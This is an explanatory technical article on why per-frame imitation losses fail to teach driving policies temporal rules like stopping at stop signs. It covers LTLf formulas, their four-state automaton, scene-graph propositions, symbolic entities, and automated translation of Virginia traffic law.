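# Training driving policies to obey rules that span time, such as stopping before continuing

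## How driving policies are trained, and what the stop rule asks of them

A learned driving policy is a neural network that maps what a car senses to steering and acceleration, several times a second. Engineers usually train it by imitation, recording a competent driver and adjusting the network until its outputs resemble the driver's. This works well for keeping to a lane or following a bend, where the right output depends on what is in front of the car at that moment. But many traffic rules concern the order of events. A clear example is the stop rule: once a stop sign controls its lane, the car must stop before passing the sign.

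Public driving models do badly at stopping for stop signs and stop lines until they are trained to do it. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real intersections as three-dimensional scenes, adding a stop sign or stop line where the original had none. They then asked two models for their plans 1.5 seconds before a law-abiding driver would have come to rest. AutoVLA planned a stop before the line in 10% of cases, and ReCogDrive never did. After four rounds of training on generated stop-sign scenes, the figures rose to 90% for AutoVLA and 67% for ReCogDrive. These percentages are rough because the final test had only two stop-controlled intersections and ten separate approaches, and it scored the models' plans without letting them drive through.

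### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest policies take one image and output two numbers. In *T4PC*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues trained one that takes an image from the front camera and outputs a steering value and an acceleration value, both between −1 and 1. An acceleration value of −1 means the hardest braking, and 1 means the strongest forward acceleration.

Larger models take more inputs. AutoVLA, for example, receives four images from each of three forward cameras, covering the last 1.5 seconds, along with the car's speed and acceleration and a navigation instruction. It outputs ten waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next five seconds, which a controller must then convert into steering and acceleration.

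A *frame* is one time step, with the policy's input and output at that step, even if the input includes a few images from just before. A *trace* is the finite sequence of frames in one drive or part of a drive.

### Learning from a recorded driver

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, sets out the usual recipe in full. The training data are pairs (oₜ, aₜ), twenty for each second of driving. Here oₜ is what the car sensed at time t, and aₜ is what the driver did: a throttle value τ, a brake value b and a steering value δ. The network sees oₜ and produces its own values τ̂, b̂ and δ̂. The penalty for that frame is

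ℓ = H(τ̂ − τ) + H(b̂ − b) + (δ̂ − δ)²

where H(x) is ½x² for errors no larger than 1 and grows more gently beyond that.

Suppose the driver is slowing for a stop line with throttle 0 and brake 0.5, while the network outputs throttle 0.3 and brake 0. The wheel is straight in both cases, so the steering term is 0. The throttle term is ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, the brake term is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, and the penalty is their sum, 0.17.

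Training has to turn that 0.17 into changes in the network's weights, of which Kieto's fairly small network has about 1.36 million. The derivative of the brake term with respect to the brake output is b̂ − b = −0.5, and the minus sign means that more brake would have cost less. *Backpropagation* carries this derivative backwards through the network, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn (the chain rule of calculus), until every weight has a derivative of its own. That number gives the rate at which the penalty changes as the weight increases. Each weight w then takes a small step the other way:

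w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Toledo and colleagues used a small step size, η = 0.0001, when training from scratch, and averaged over batches of 256 images before each step.

L is the total penalty over the N frames of the training set:

L = (1/N) · Σₜ ℓ(network's output on oₜ, aₜ)

This is a *per-input loss*, a penalty computed from one frame alone and summed over frames (dividing by N only changes the scale). Because the order of a sum doesn't matter, shuffling the frames of a drive doesn't change L, so L is the same whether the car stopped and then went or went and then stopped. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, calls this kind of imitation the dominant approach and describes its data as "temporally independent samples".

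The sum also weights a stop by the number of frames it lasts. At Kieto's frame rate, a two-second stop takes up 40 of the 1,200 frames in a minute of driving, and only 2.0% of the samples in Kieto's training set contain any braking. A network can therefore reach a low average error while performing poorly in the few moments that determine whether it obeys the stop rule.

The loss measures only how closely the network matches the recorded driver, so it doesn't penalize copying illegal driving. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) reports that the human who supplied its recordings avoids collisions but "ignores traffic lights and stop signs". A network that copied those recordings perfectly would have a loss of zero and still ignore stop signs.

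### Recorded traces and rollouts

In a recorded trace, every input comes from somewhere the driver took the car. When the policy drives, its output at each frame affects its input at the next. A trace produced this way is called a *rollout*, and it can include situations that no recording contains.

Kieto restates a known worst-case bound. If a policy errs at a rate ε on the driver's own frames, its extra loss over a drive of T frames can grow as fast as T²ε. The two factors of T arise because a first mistake can happen at any frame, and the car may then spend all the remaining frames somewhere unfamiliar. Kieto's own policy drove for hours on empty simulated roads without a collision, but the bound explains why a small error on recorded frames is weak evidence that a policy can drive.

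Luo and colleagues observed the problem in a test where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Training on frames from an expert's drives raised AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans from 26% to 58%. But when the same model controlled the car in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of episodes, up from 36% before the training. They reduced collisions to 12% of episodes by letting the model drive, having a rule-based expert supply the correct plan for each situation the model reached, and training the model on those plans.

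Collecting rollouts from a half-trained policy on a public road is unsafe, so researchers mostly use simulators. *CARLA* (2017) introduced the most relevant one here, an open-source simulator of urban driving. It renders what the car's cameras would see, moves the car according to the policy's output, and gives the exact position of every moving object and the state of every traffic light. CARLA is still in use. The Bench2Drive benchmark runs on it, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes that benchmark as fully closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions affect what it meets next. *LaWanle* (2026) leaves out CARLA's benchmarks because game-engine images and a small stock of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. A drop in stop-sign violations in CARLA may therefore not carry over to real roads.

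Rollouts alone don't teach a policy the stop rule if nothing in the training scores it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies entirely on rollouts, with rewards for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions and for running red lights. They set no penalty for crossing a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop lines from the much more common yield lines. They then watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. The policy stopped at signs only when another vehicle was approaching, which fits training that penalized collisions but not crossing stop lines. In 62% of the violations, there was no other vehicle it had to deal with. In 24%, it stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

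Choosing where the traces come from is separate from choosing how to score them. For example, Luo and colleagues used corrective training that took its inputs from rollouts but still compared the model with the expert one frame at a time.

### From pixels to propositions

Before a program can score how a car responds to a stop sign, it has to establish that there is a sign and that it applies to the car. A camera image is a grid of several hundred thousand unlabelled pixels. Scoring the stop rule requires two *propositions*, statements that are true or false at each frame: hasStop, meaning that a stop sign controls the car's lane, and isStopped.

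Detecting objects gets only part of the way. A detector can draw a box around a stop sign, but at a crossroads that sign may belong to the cross street. The missing information is a relation between the sign and a lane, and Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a doctoral dissertation, supplies it with a *scene graph*: a graph of the objects in a driving scene and their relations. For a car approaching a stop line, the part that matters is very small:

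- Ego (the car itself) → isIn → Lane 2
- Stop Line → controlsTrafficOf → Lane 2
- Ego has the attribute speed

Two short queries on this graph give the propositions' values. hasStop is true if a stop line controls any lane that Ego is in. isStopped is true if Ego's speed is below a small threshold, which Toledo and colleagues set at 0.1 metres per second.

In CARLA, a program can build the graph from the simulator's records, so the propositions are always correct. The graph may even include a pedestrian no camera can see because a truck is in the way. On a real road, a second network would have to build the graph from images. If it missed a stop sign, hasStop would be false and the stop rule would never apply.

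### The stop rule in two traces

The example is based on section 46.2-821 of the Code of Virginia. A driver facing a stop sign must, "immediately before entering such intersection, stop at a clearly marked stop line". If there is no line, the driver must stop before the near crosswalk, and if there is no crosswalk either, at the nearest point with a view of the traffic on the other road. The driver must also yield the right-of-way before proceeding. The stop rule keeps the central requirement, to stop and then cross, but leaves out yielding and exactly where to stop. Toledo writes the rule as a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a language for rules about the order of events.

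A rule about traffic lights can be checked from a single frame. If the light for the car's lane is red or yellow, the car must brake, which Toledo and colleagues define as an acceleration output of −0.25 or lower. The input determines whether the rule applies, and the output determines whether the policy obeyed it. If the policy outputs +0.30 at a red light, it is wrong by 0.55, and backpropagation can use that error. A single frame doesn't provide such an error for "stop before continuing" because, as Toledo and colleagues observe, whether the car should accelerate or brake depends on whether it has already stopped.

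Toledo's dissertation shows a violation by TCP, a camera-based policy that ranked near the top of CARLA's public leaderboard. At 9.5 seconds into the drive, no stop line controls the lane, so hasStop is false. At 21 and 22 seconds, hasStop is true and isStopped is false. At 23 seconds, hasStop is false again because the car has driven past the stop line. The car is travelling at least 7 miles per hour in all four frames.

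Two invented traces illustrate the difficulty. Frames are one second apart, the car holds each acceleration until the next frame, and hasStop becomes true when the car is within 10 metres of the stop line. The position columns give the distance to the stop line and the speed. Acceleration is in metres per second squared.

| Frame | hasStop | Stopping trace: position | isStopped | Acceleration | Rolling trace: position | isStopped | Acceleration |
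|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | 15 m, 6 m/s | false | 0 | 15 m, 6 m/s | false | 0 |
| 2 | true | 9 m, 6 m/s | false | −2 | 9 m, 6 m/s | false | −4 |
| 3 | true | 4 m, 4 m/s | false | −4 | 5 m, 2 m/s | false | 0 |
| 4 | true | 2 m, 0 m/s | true | +2 | 3 m, 2 m/s | false | 0 |
| 5 | true | 1 m, 2 m/s | false | +2 | 1 m, 2 m/s | false | +2 |
| 6 | false | 2 m past, 4 m/s | false | 0 | 2 m past, 4 m/s | false | 0 |

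The first car obeys the stop rule and the second breaks it, but it is hard to identify the frame in which the second car goes wrong. In frame 2 it brakes twice as hard as the first car. In frames 3 and 4 it coasts at walking pace or slightly faster, and it still has room to stop, since with 3 metres left, braking gently at 0.7 metres per second squared would bring it to rest at the line. In frame 5 it accelerates towards the line, but the first car does the same from the same place at the same speed, and the second could still have stopped by braking at 2 metres per second squared. By frame 6 it has broken the rule, but it is now in the intersection, where it should keep driving. This leaves open what a loss would have to compute to pick out the wrong frame.

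## Writing the stop rule in temporal logic and compiling it

To catch the second car's violation, an engineer has to state the stop rule as a condition on the whole trace. A formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is true or false of a trace. A program can compile the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that processes the trace one frame at a time and accepts or rejects it.

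### The operators

The definition comes from *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013). Formulas combine propositions such as hasStop and isStopped using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if–then). Temporal operators connect one frame with others. Here φ and ψ stand for any two formulas, and the trace has n frames.

| Formula | Name | True at frame i when |
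|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | i < n, and φ is true at frame i + 1 |
| ¬X¬φ | weak next | i = n, or φ is true at frame i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some frame j, from i to n, and φ is true at every frame from i to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some frame from i to n |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every frame from i to n |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at frame 1. Next and until are the only basic temporal operators, since F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

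The sign first controls the lane at frame 2 of both invented traces. At that frame, the formula hasStop U isStopped is true in the stopping trace, because the car is at rest in frame 4 and hasStop is true in frames 2 and 3. It is false in the rolling trace, because isStopped is never true. Until places no condition on φ in frame j itself, which matters for the stop rule.

Linear temporal logic originally described programs that run forever, so its traces were infinite. A drive ends, and this changes what some formulas mean. At the last frame, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next frame. So ¬X hasStop is true if either the next frame has no stop sign or the current frame is the last one.

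The change is larger when "always" and "eventually" are nested. Over an infinite trace, G F ¬hasStop means that the car keeps getting clear of stop signs. On a finite trace, the formula must also hold at the last frame, where "eventually" can only refer to that frame, so the whole formula only requires that hasStop is false there. De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G also reduces to a condition on the last frame, so an engineer can't safely copy a formula from work on infinite traces without checking what it means on a finite one.

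Finite automata can express every property that LTLf can, and some that it can't. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no LTLf formula picks out exactly the traces with an even number of frames, though a two-state automaton does. This limit doesn't affect the stop rule, which doesn't require that kind of counting.

### The published formula

Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, combined LTLf with a language for asking questions of a scene graph. Toledo calls it Scene Graph Language and builds it from three functions. relSet(S, r) collects everything to which the objects in a set S have the relation r, and relSetR follows the relation backwards. filterByAttr keeps the objects whose attribute passes a test. A proposition compares the size of the resulting set with a number:

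- hasStop: size(relSet(Ego, isIn) ∩ relSet(stopLine, controlsTrafficOf)) > 0
- isStopped: size(filterByAttr(Ego, speed, x < ε)) = 1

Here ∩ keeps the lanes that belong to both sets, and ε is the small speed threshold. With these two propositions, Toledo writes the stop rule as:

G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))

The part before the arrow, ¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop, is true when no stop sign controls the lane in this frame but one does in the next. This happens once on a normal approach, so each approach triggers the stop requirement once. The X after the arrow shifts evaluation to the next frame, where hasStop first becomes true.

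From there, hasStop U isStopped would require the car to stop, with the sign controlling its lane in every frame before it does. The added G hasStop prevents a false violation when a trace ends during the approach, while the car still has room to stop. G hasStop is true in that case because the sign controls the lane until the trace ends. The outer G applies the rule at every frame, so it also covers the next sign down the road.

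The part in the inner brackets is equivalent to (hasStop U isStopped) ∨ G hasStop, which is known as weak until. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses U for weak until, X for weak next and N for ordinary next. Under those conventions, the G hasStop clause would be redundant.

Toledo's formula still works if the convention for X changes, as long as the change applies to both occurrences of X. If only the first X were read as weak, the part before the arrow would be true and the part after it false at the last frame of any drive that ends away from a stop sign. Nearly every ordinary drive would therefore violate the formula.

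### The four-state automaton

Toledo compiles the formula once, before the drive begins, using a program called LTLf2DFA. The resulting automaton has four states. Each row below gives the next state for each combination of the two propositions.

| Current state | hasStop, isStopped | hasStop, moving | no hasStop, isStopped | no hasStop, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (start): no stop owed | S1 | S1 | S2 | S2 |
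| S2: no sign controls the lane | S1 | S3 | S2 | S2 |
| S3: stop owed | S1 | S3 | S2 | S4 |
| S4: rule broken | S4 | S4 | S4 | S4 |

The automaton accepts a trace that ends in S1, S2 or S3 and rejects one that ends in S4. No transition leads from S4 to another state, so after one violation the trace is rejected whatever the car does later. The automaton starts in S1, and it is also in S1 when the car has stopped at a sign but not yet passed it.

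The violation by TCP, the camera-based policy in Toledo's example, runs through the table as follows.

| Time | hasStop | isStopped | State after this frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 s | false | false | S2 |
| 21 s | true | false | S3 |
| 22 s | true | false | S3 |
| 23 s | false | false | S4 |

The stopping trace from the earlier example passes through S2, S3, S3, S1, S1 and S2, so the automaton accepts it. The rolling trace passes through S2, S3, S3, S3, S3 and S4. Frame 5 is identical in both traces, but the stopping car enters it in S1 and the rolling car in S3, so the automaton state supplies the history that the frame lacks.

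The automaton reaches S4 only in frame 6, so it doesn't identify the frame where the second driver went wrong. Using that late result to correct earlier outputs is a separate problem.

### Testing the formula

Toledo describes the formula as "a necessary but insufficient specification" of the law and acknowledges two gaps. One is that the car may stop anywhere while the sign controls its lane. In the invented traces, hasStop becomes true 10 metres before the line. If the car stops 8 metres short, behind another car waiting at the line, the automaton moves from S3 to S1. The car can then follow the other one across without stopping again. Replacing isStopped with a proposition such as "stopped within 3 metres of the line" would close this gap, if the scene graph recorded the distance.

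The other acknowledged gap concerns successive signs on the same lane. hasStop is true when any stop line controls the lane, so if a second line starts to apply while the first still applies, hasStop stays true. After one stop the automaton stays in S1, and the car may drive past both lines.

The transition table shows two more gaps. A trace that begins under a sign creates no duty to stop, because the part before the arrow requires a frame without a sign followed by a frame with one. Deleting frame 1 from the rolling trace removes the only such pair, so the automaton stays in S1 until the car has passed the line, then moves to S2 and accepts the trace, which it rejects when frame 1 is included.

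This problem affects anyone who cuts long drives into short clips. Starting the automaton in S2 would fix it for the rolling car, since hasStop in the first frame would then create a duty. But a clip of the stopping trace that begins at frame 5, just after the lawful stop, would go to S3 and then S4, so neither starting state is right for every clip. The safe solution is to carry the automaton state over from the end of the previous clip.

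The second gap lets a car stop too late. The until operator doesn't require hasStop to be true in the frame where isStopped becomes true, so the automaton goes from S3 to S2 if the car is at rest in the first frame after the sign. By then, the car may be in the intersection.

The frame rate limits how far past the line this can happen, because the car has to lose all its speed between two frames. If its strongest braking is a and the interval between frames is Δ, it can travel at most ½aΔ². With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 4 metres at one frame per second, 1 metre at two and 1 centimetre at twenty. Replacing isStopped with hasStop ∧ isStopped removes the gap. Low frame rates also cause the opposite error, since a real but very brief stop can fall between two frames.

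Errors in the propositions can be more harmful than any of these gaps. Suppose a perception network misses the stop line in frame 3 of the stopping trace. The automaton is in S3, hasStop appears to be false and the car is moving, so the automaton enters S4. The car stops correctly one second later, but the verdict can't change. Toledo acknowledges that perception errors would directly affect the monitor's verdicts.

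Finally, a car satisfies the formula if it stops at the line and never moves again, or if it never leaves its parking space. The stop rule only forbids certain movements, so a policy trained on it alone could score perfectly by standing still.

Avoiding this requires a separate rule about progress. Let w stand for hasStop ∧ isStopped. Then ¬F(w ∧ X w ∧ X X w ∧ …), with N copies of w, forbids the car from waiting at a sign for N frames in a row. Scene Graph Language has a shorthand for such repetition. At 20 frames per second, a limit of 30 seconds means N = 600. A fixed limit would penalize a car waiting for a gap in heavy traffic, so w should also include a proposition that the way is clear.

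None of the nine temporal formulas in Toledo's dissertation expresses the stop rule. The closest one forbids stopping for no reason but exempts frames in which a stop sign controls the lane.

### How much of the traffic code LTLf can express

The stop rule is one small part of Virginia's traffic law. In *Scene Flow Specifications*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) went through the 207 numbered sections of the state code's chapter on traffic regulation and judged which ones LTLf could express over a scene graph.

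| Group | Sections | Share of all 207 | Share of the 114 that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't apply to an automated car | 93 | 44.9% | – |
| Fully expressible | 87 | 42.0% | 76.3% |
| Partly expressible | 8 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Not expressible: needs objects tracked over time | 15 | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| Not expressible: wording too vague | 4 | 1.9% | 3.5% |

The abstract of Toledo's dissertation gives the result as "76% of the rules in the Virginia driving code". That is 87 of the 114 sections that apply to automated cars, or 42% of the whole chapter. The 93 sections that don't apply to them are mostly administrative or concern human limits, such as a ban on driving more than thirteen hours in a day.

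These counts rest largely on judgement. Toledo writes out nine formulas, covering six sections. Only two of the six are among the 87 sections that LTLf is claimed to express in full. Three are partly expressible, including section 46.2-821, the source of the stop rule. The sixth, on following too closely, is in the group that needs tracking, and Toledo's formulas for it are approximations.

### Rules about particular vehicles

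The rule on following distance shows why 15 sections need tracking. A proposition such as tooClose is either true or false, so it doesn't record which vehicle the car is too close to. If following means being too close in two successive frames, the rule is G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose). A car that is too close to a van in one frame, changes lanes and is too close to another car in the next breaks this rule, although it hasn't followed either vehicle.

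We can't write a separate formula for each vehicle in advance, because nobody knows which vehicles a drive will include. Right-of-way rules have the same problem. Under section 46.2-820, when two vehicles reach an intersection at about the same time, the one on the left must yield to the one on the right. Checking this means following both vehicles until one has gone. Woodlief and colleagues found that plain LTLf over scene graphs can't encode five of the 12 sections in the code's article on right of way.

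Their language, SceneFlow, solves this with *symbolic entities*, variables that stand for the same object throughout a trace. The rule becomes ¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ X tooCloseTo(e)) for every vehicle e. To check it, the monitor runs a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle that e could stand for, and starts new copies at every frame. In the lane-change example, the car is too close to the van only in the first frame and to the other vehicle only in the second, so neither vehicle's copy reports a violation.

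With symbolic entities, the language covers the 15 sections and the missing parts of the 8 partly expressible ones. That brings the total to 110 of 114, or 96%. The remaining four are catch-all provisions, such as the ban on reckless driving.

Section 46.2-821 gains its duty to yield. Let e₁ and e₂ be vehicles and j an intersection:

(atInter(e₁, j) ∧ ¬atInter(e₂, j) ∧ hasStop(e₂) ∧ X(atInter(e₁, j) ∧ atInter(e₂, j))) → X X((atInter(e₂, j) ∧ ¬fullyInInter(e₂, j)) U ¬atInter(e₁, j))

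If e₁ is already at the intersection when e₂ arrives at a stop sign, then e₂ must stay out of the intersection until e₁ has left. Unlike the stop formula, this one has no extra clause for a trace that ends while both are waiting, so such a trace would be a violation under the strict definition of until. The SceneFlow monitor avoids this by reporting only copies that have reached a state from which the formula can no longer come true.

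The formula still depends on where a car stops. *Scene Flow Specifications* reports three failures to yield in one recorded CARLA scenario, all because a vehicle stopped several metres behind the line. Under the definition of atInter, the vehicle hadn't arrived, so it had no place in the order.

Symbolic entities could also separate successive stop signs. With a variable for each stop line and a proposition that the car has stopped at that line, the rule would require a separate stop at each line.

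The main difficulties are in computation and perception. For a formula with three symbolic entities, Woodlief and colleagues estimate that checking their 33 recorded traces naively would take about 10²⁸⁰⁰⁰ automata. They reduced this to about 10⁸, mainly by restricting each variable to one type of object and delaying the choice of object until it affects the result.

The perception problem is harder to remove, because the scene graph must give an object the same identity in every frame, even when a truck hides it for a while. CARLA supplies these identities, but real video doesn't. In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) used LTLf with symbolic entities to search 850 real driving logs of 15 seconds each. The open-source program that built their scene graphs didn't keep an object's label from one frame to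 the next, so they had to add a tracker. Most of the remaining errors came from poor tracking.

Another approach adds names to the logic itself. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides the road into a grid and adds an operator that stores a vehicle's current cell under a name, so a later part of the formula can refer back to it. The logic is for planning and testing on highways, with checks that run before the drive.

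### Signal temporal logic

LTLf measures time only in frames. At twenty frames per second, a requirement to stay stopped for one second takes about twenty copies of isStopped, and the formula has to change if the frame rate does. Signal temporal logic (STL) handles durations directly. *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Yang and Deshmukh) describes it as a logic for continuous, real-valued signals. Its basic statements compare numbers, and its operators take time limits in seconds, so G[0,1](speed < 0.1) means that the speed stays below 0.1 for the next second. STL also gives a robustness value, which measures how far a trace is from breaking or meeting the formula.

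STL is well suited to rules about distances and speeds. *Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules for automated vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) uses it to formally define safe driving. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns short STL formulas that predict violations from sensor data.

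The advantage is smaller for the stop rule, which concerns the order of two yes-or-no facts. One of them, whether a stop line controls the lane, has no natural numerical scale. The order can be written directly in LTLf, and the formula compiles into an automaton with four states.

### Translating traffic law automatically

Writing these formulas by hand is slow and needs someone who knows both the law and the logic. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. Two models, each run at two randomness settings, propose four formulas for the same legal text. A program compiles the formulas into automata and finds short traces that some accept and others reject. A language model judges whether each trace is consistent with the text, and the four proposers revise their formulas using these judgements. This repeats until the formulas largely agree.

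Traffic law is much harder for this purpose than the usual test material. The four first attempts had the same meaning for 86.7% of entries in a benchmark of robot instructions, which average 9 words, but for only 25.0% of the Virginia sections, which average 273 words.

Saha and colleagues ran the system on 108 of the 114 applicable sections, leaving out six for which people had already written formulas. It settled on a formula for 107 of them, but one formula was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers examined one of the shortest traces that the formula rejects and decided whether it broke the law. A majority agreed that it did in 89 cases (83.9%).

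The main obstacle observed was missing propositions. A language model had prepared a list of 352, but the list lacked many of the distances, speeds and named places in the law. For the section on aggressive driving, which lists several kinds of conduct, the system produced G ¬ego_aggressive_driving. That formula is valid, but somebody would still have to define ego_aggressive_driving, which is the difficult part.

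Saha and colleagues acknowledge that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct. The shortest trace that the stop formula rejects has three frames: no sign, then a sign with the car moving, then no sign with the car still moving. Any reviewer would call that a violation, so the formula would pass the check. But it would still wrongly accept traces in which the car stops in the wrong place, stops once for two signs or stops just past the line, as well as clips that begin under a sign. The check would miss these errors because it doesn't cover accepted traces.

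One of the system's formulas has a similar gap. Section 46.2-829 requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit. The system translated "as quickly as" with F, and Saha and colleagues count this among the system's strengths. But F only requires the driver to pull over at some point before the trace ends. A driver who ignores the siren and stops in the right-hand lane ten minutes later, away from any intersection, satisfies the formula. Saha and colleagues propose adding accepted traces to future reviews, and a reviewer who saw this one would have reason to reject the translation.

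## What a loss on single frames can and cannot express

To train a policy on the stop rule, a loss has to penalize a violation more than a lawful drive. Toledo and colleagues compute their penalty from one frame at a time, and they report that it can't handle the stop rule directly, because the right output depends on whether the car has already stopped. They describe the rule as "not amenable to ascribing a particular loss based on a single input-output pair".

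That remark is about one method and comes without a proof. A short proof extends it to every per-input loss that does not penalize lawful drivers.

### The proof

The stopping and rolling traces in the earlier table together contain three kinds of frame when each frame is described only by hasStop and isStopped.

| Kind of frame | Stopping trace | Rolling trace |
|---|---|---|
| No sign, moving | 2 | 2 |
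| Sign, moving | 3 | 4 |
| Sign, at rest | 1 | 0 |

Let ℓ be the penalty for one frame. It can be any nonnegative function of the kind of frame, and the loss for a trace is the sum of the penalties of its frames. Suppose this loss is zero on every trace that obeys the stop rule.

1. The stopping trace obeys the rule, so its penalties add up to zero.
2. Numbers that are never negative add up to zero only if each of them is zero. So ℓ is zero for all three kinds of frame.
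3. The rolling trace contains only the first two kinds, so its loss is also zero.

The loss therefore can't distinguish the two traces. A lawful driver moves under the sign both before and after stopping, so a loss that doesn't penalize lawful drivers can't penalize moving under the sign.

The proof holds even if every frame records the exact distance to the line, the speed and the acceleration, so it does not depend on describing the frames coarsely. Frame 5, with the car near the sign at 2 metres per second and accelerating, is the same in both traces.

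A third car could match the rolling car exactly for four frames and then stop. In frame 5 it is 1 metre from the line, moving at 2 metres per second, and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It comes to rest at the line, where the sign still controls its lane, and then drives on. This is lawful, so a loss that is zero on lawful traces gives no penalty to its first four frames, which are also the rolling car's first four. The rolling car's last two frames match the last two of the stopping trace, so they get no penalty either.

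The violation is the beginning of one lawful drive joined to the end of another. Its frames have the same frame numbers as the matching frames in those drives, so the result also holds for a loss whose penalties depend on time.

### Allowing negative penalties

The proof assumes that penalties are never negative. A loss that rewarded the car for being at rest under a sign, say with a penalty of −1, would separate the stopping trace from the rolling one, but it would fail when a drive includes two signs. In the next table, "clear" means no sign controls the lane, and the other entries describe the car under a sign.

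| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at both signs | clear | moving | at rest | moving | clear | moving | at rest | moving | clear |
| Stops only at the first | clear | moving | at rest | at rest | moving | clear | moving | moving | clear |

The second driver ignored one sign but waited longer at the other, so both drives contain three clear frames, four moving frames and two frames at rest. Any sum that assigns a fixed value to each kind of frame therefore gives both drives the same total, and no threshold on that total can separate the two drives.

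This version matters for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect reward, usually summed over individual steps. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours and an ordering of trajectories. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results are counterexamples and don't give a general condition for which tasks fail. They are a precedent for the argument here, but the argument about the stop rule rests on the two nine-frame drives and holds only for frames described by these two propositions.

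### When a single frame does reveal a violation

The first proof works because every frame of the rolling trace also occurs in some lawful trace. If a car goes through fast enough, at least one frame of its trace occurs in no lawful trace.

Suppose that cars accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared and brake at no more than 8, and that the sign's zone begins 10 metres before the line. A car at distance d from the line and speed v could be part of a lawful drive for either of two reasons:

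- It can still stop before the line, which requires v² ≤ 2 · 8 · d.
- It has already stopped somewhere in the 10 − d metres behind it, which requires v² ≤ 2 · 3 · (10 − d).

If neither condition holds, that one frame proves a violation. For example, when a car crosses the line at 10 metres per second, v² is 100, which exceeds the second limit of 60. The two limits are equal 2.7 metres from the line, at a speed of 6.6 metres per second (about 24 kilometres per hour). A car that stays below that speed as it passes the sign never produces a frame that proves a violation. A per-input loss on exact position and speed could therefore penalize drivers who ignore the sign at full speed, but it would miss every driver who rolls through slowly without stopping.

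### Demanding one way of complying

The proof also leaves room for a loss that penalizes some lawful drives. For example, a loss could require a car moving under the sign to brake at least hard enough to stop at the line. From distance d and speed v, constant braking of v²/2d does this. If a is the acceleration that the policy chooses, the penalty for a frame is

ℓ = max(0, a + v²/2d)

while the car is moving under the sign, and zero otherwise.

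The rolling car's penalties are 0.4 in frame 3, 0.67 in frame 4 and 4 in frame 5, for a total of 5.07. The stopping car's total is 4, all from frame 5, when it is pulling away after a lawful stop 2 metres short of the line. If it had braked at a steady 2 metres per second squared from frame 2, it would have stopped exactly at the line with zero loss.

As long as at least one frame falls inside the zone, a car with zero loss can't cross the line without stopping first. But many lawful drives have a positive loss, so the loss is stricter than the law. This strictness has some legal support, because the Virginia statute requires a stop at the line, but someone still had to choose that way of complying and build it into the loss.

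Control engineers meet the same problem when a robot has to visit places in order. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) note that a cost summed over time steps can't easily express such a task, because the designer would need to know in advance when the robot should reach each place. A cost that penalized distance from the scheduled place at each moment would also penalize a robot that visited every place in order but on a different schedule. They instead used a temporal-logic loss on the whole trajectory to train a controller that took two simulated vehicles through three waypoints each, in the required order and without collisions.

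### Three separate difficulties

A policy can fail to learn the stop rule because the loss can't express it, because the policy has no memory, or because the training doesn't identify which of the policy's outputs to change. Solving one of these problems doesn't necessarily solve the others.

If an engineer replaces the per-input loss with the automaton's verdict on the whole trace, the loss expresses the rule correctly. But a policy that computes its output from the current input alone may still be unable to act differently before and after a stop. The verdict also doesn't show which earlier output to change.

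Adding the automaton state to every frame would solve the problems of expression and memory. A loss could penalize any frame in S4, the state for a broken rule, and the policy could tell from its input whether it still had to stop. The problem of blame would remain, because by the time the car reaches S4, it is too late to stop.

Assigning blame to earlier frames can be a problem even when the other two problems are absent. Toledo describes a CARLA run in which a driving system called Interfuser failed to follow a curve and crossed into the opposing lane. One frame is enough to show that the car is in the wrong lane, and the system needs no memory to stay out of it. But the steering error happened in earlier frames, so correcting only the output in that frame would be too late, and passing blame back to the earlier outputs requires separate methods.

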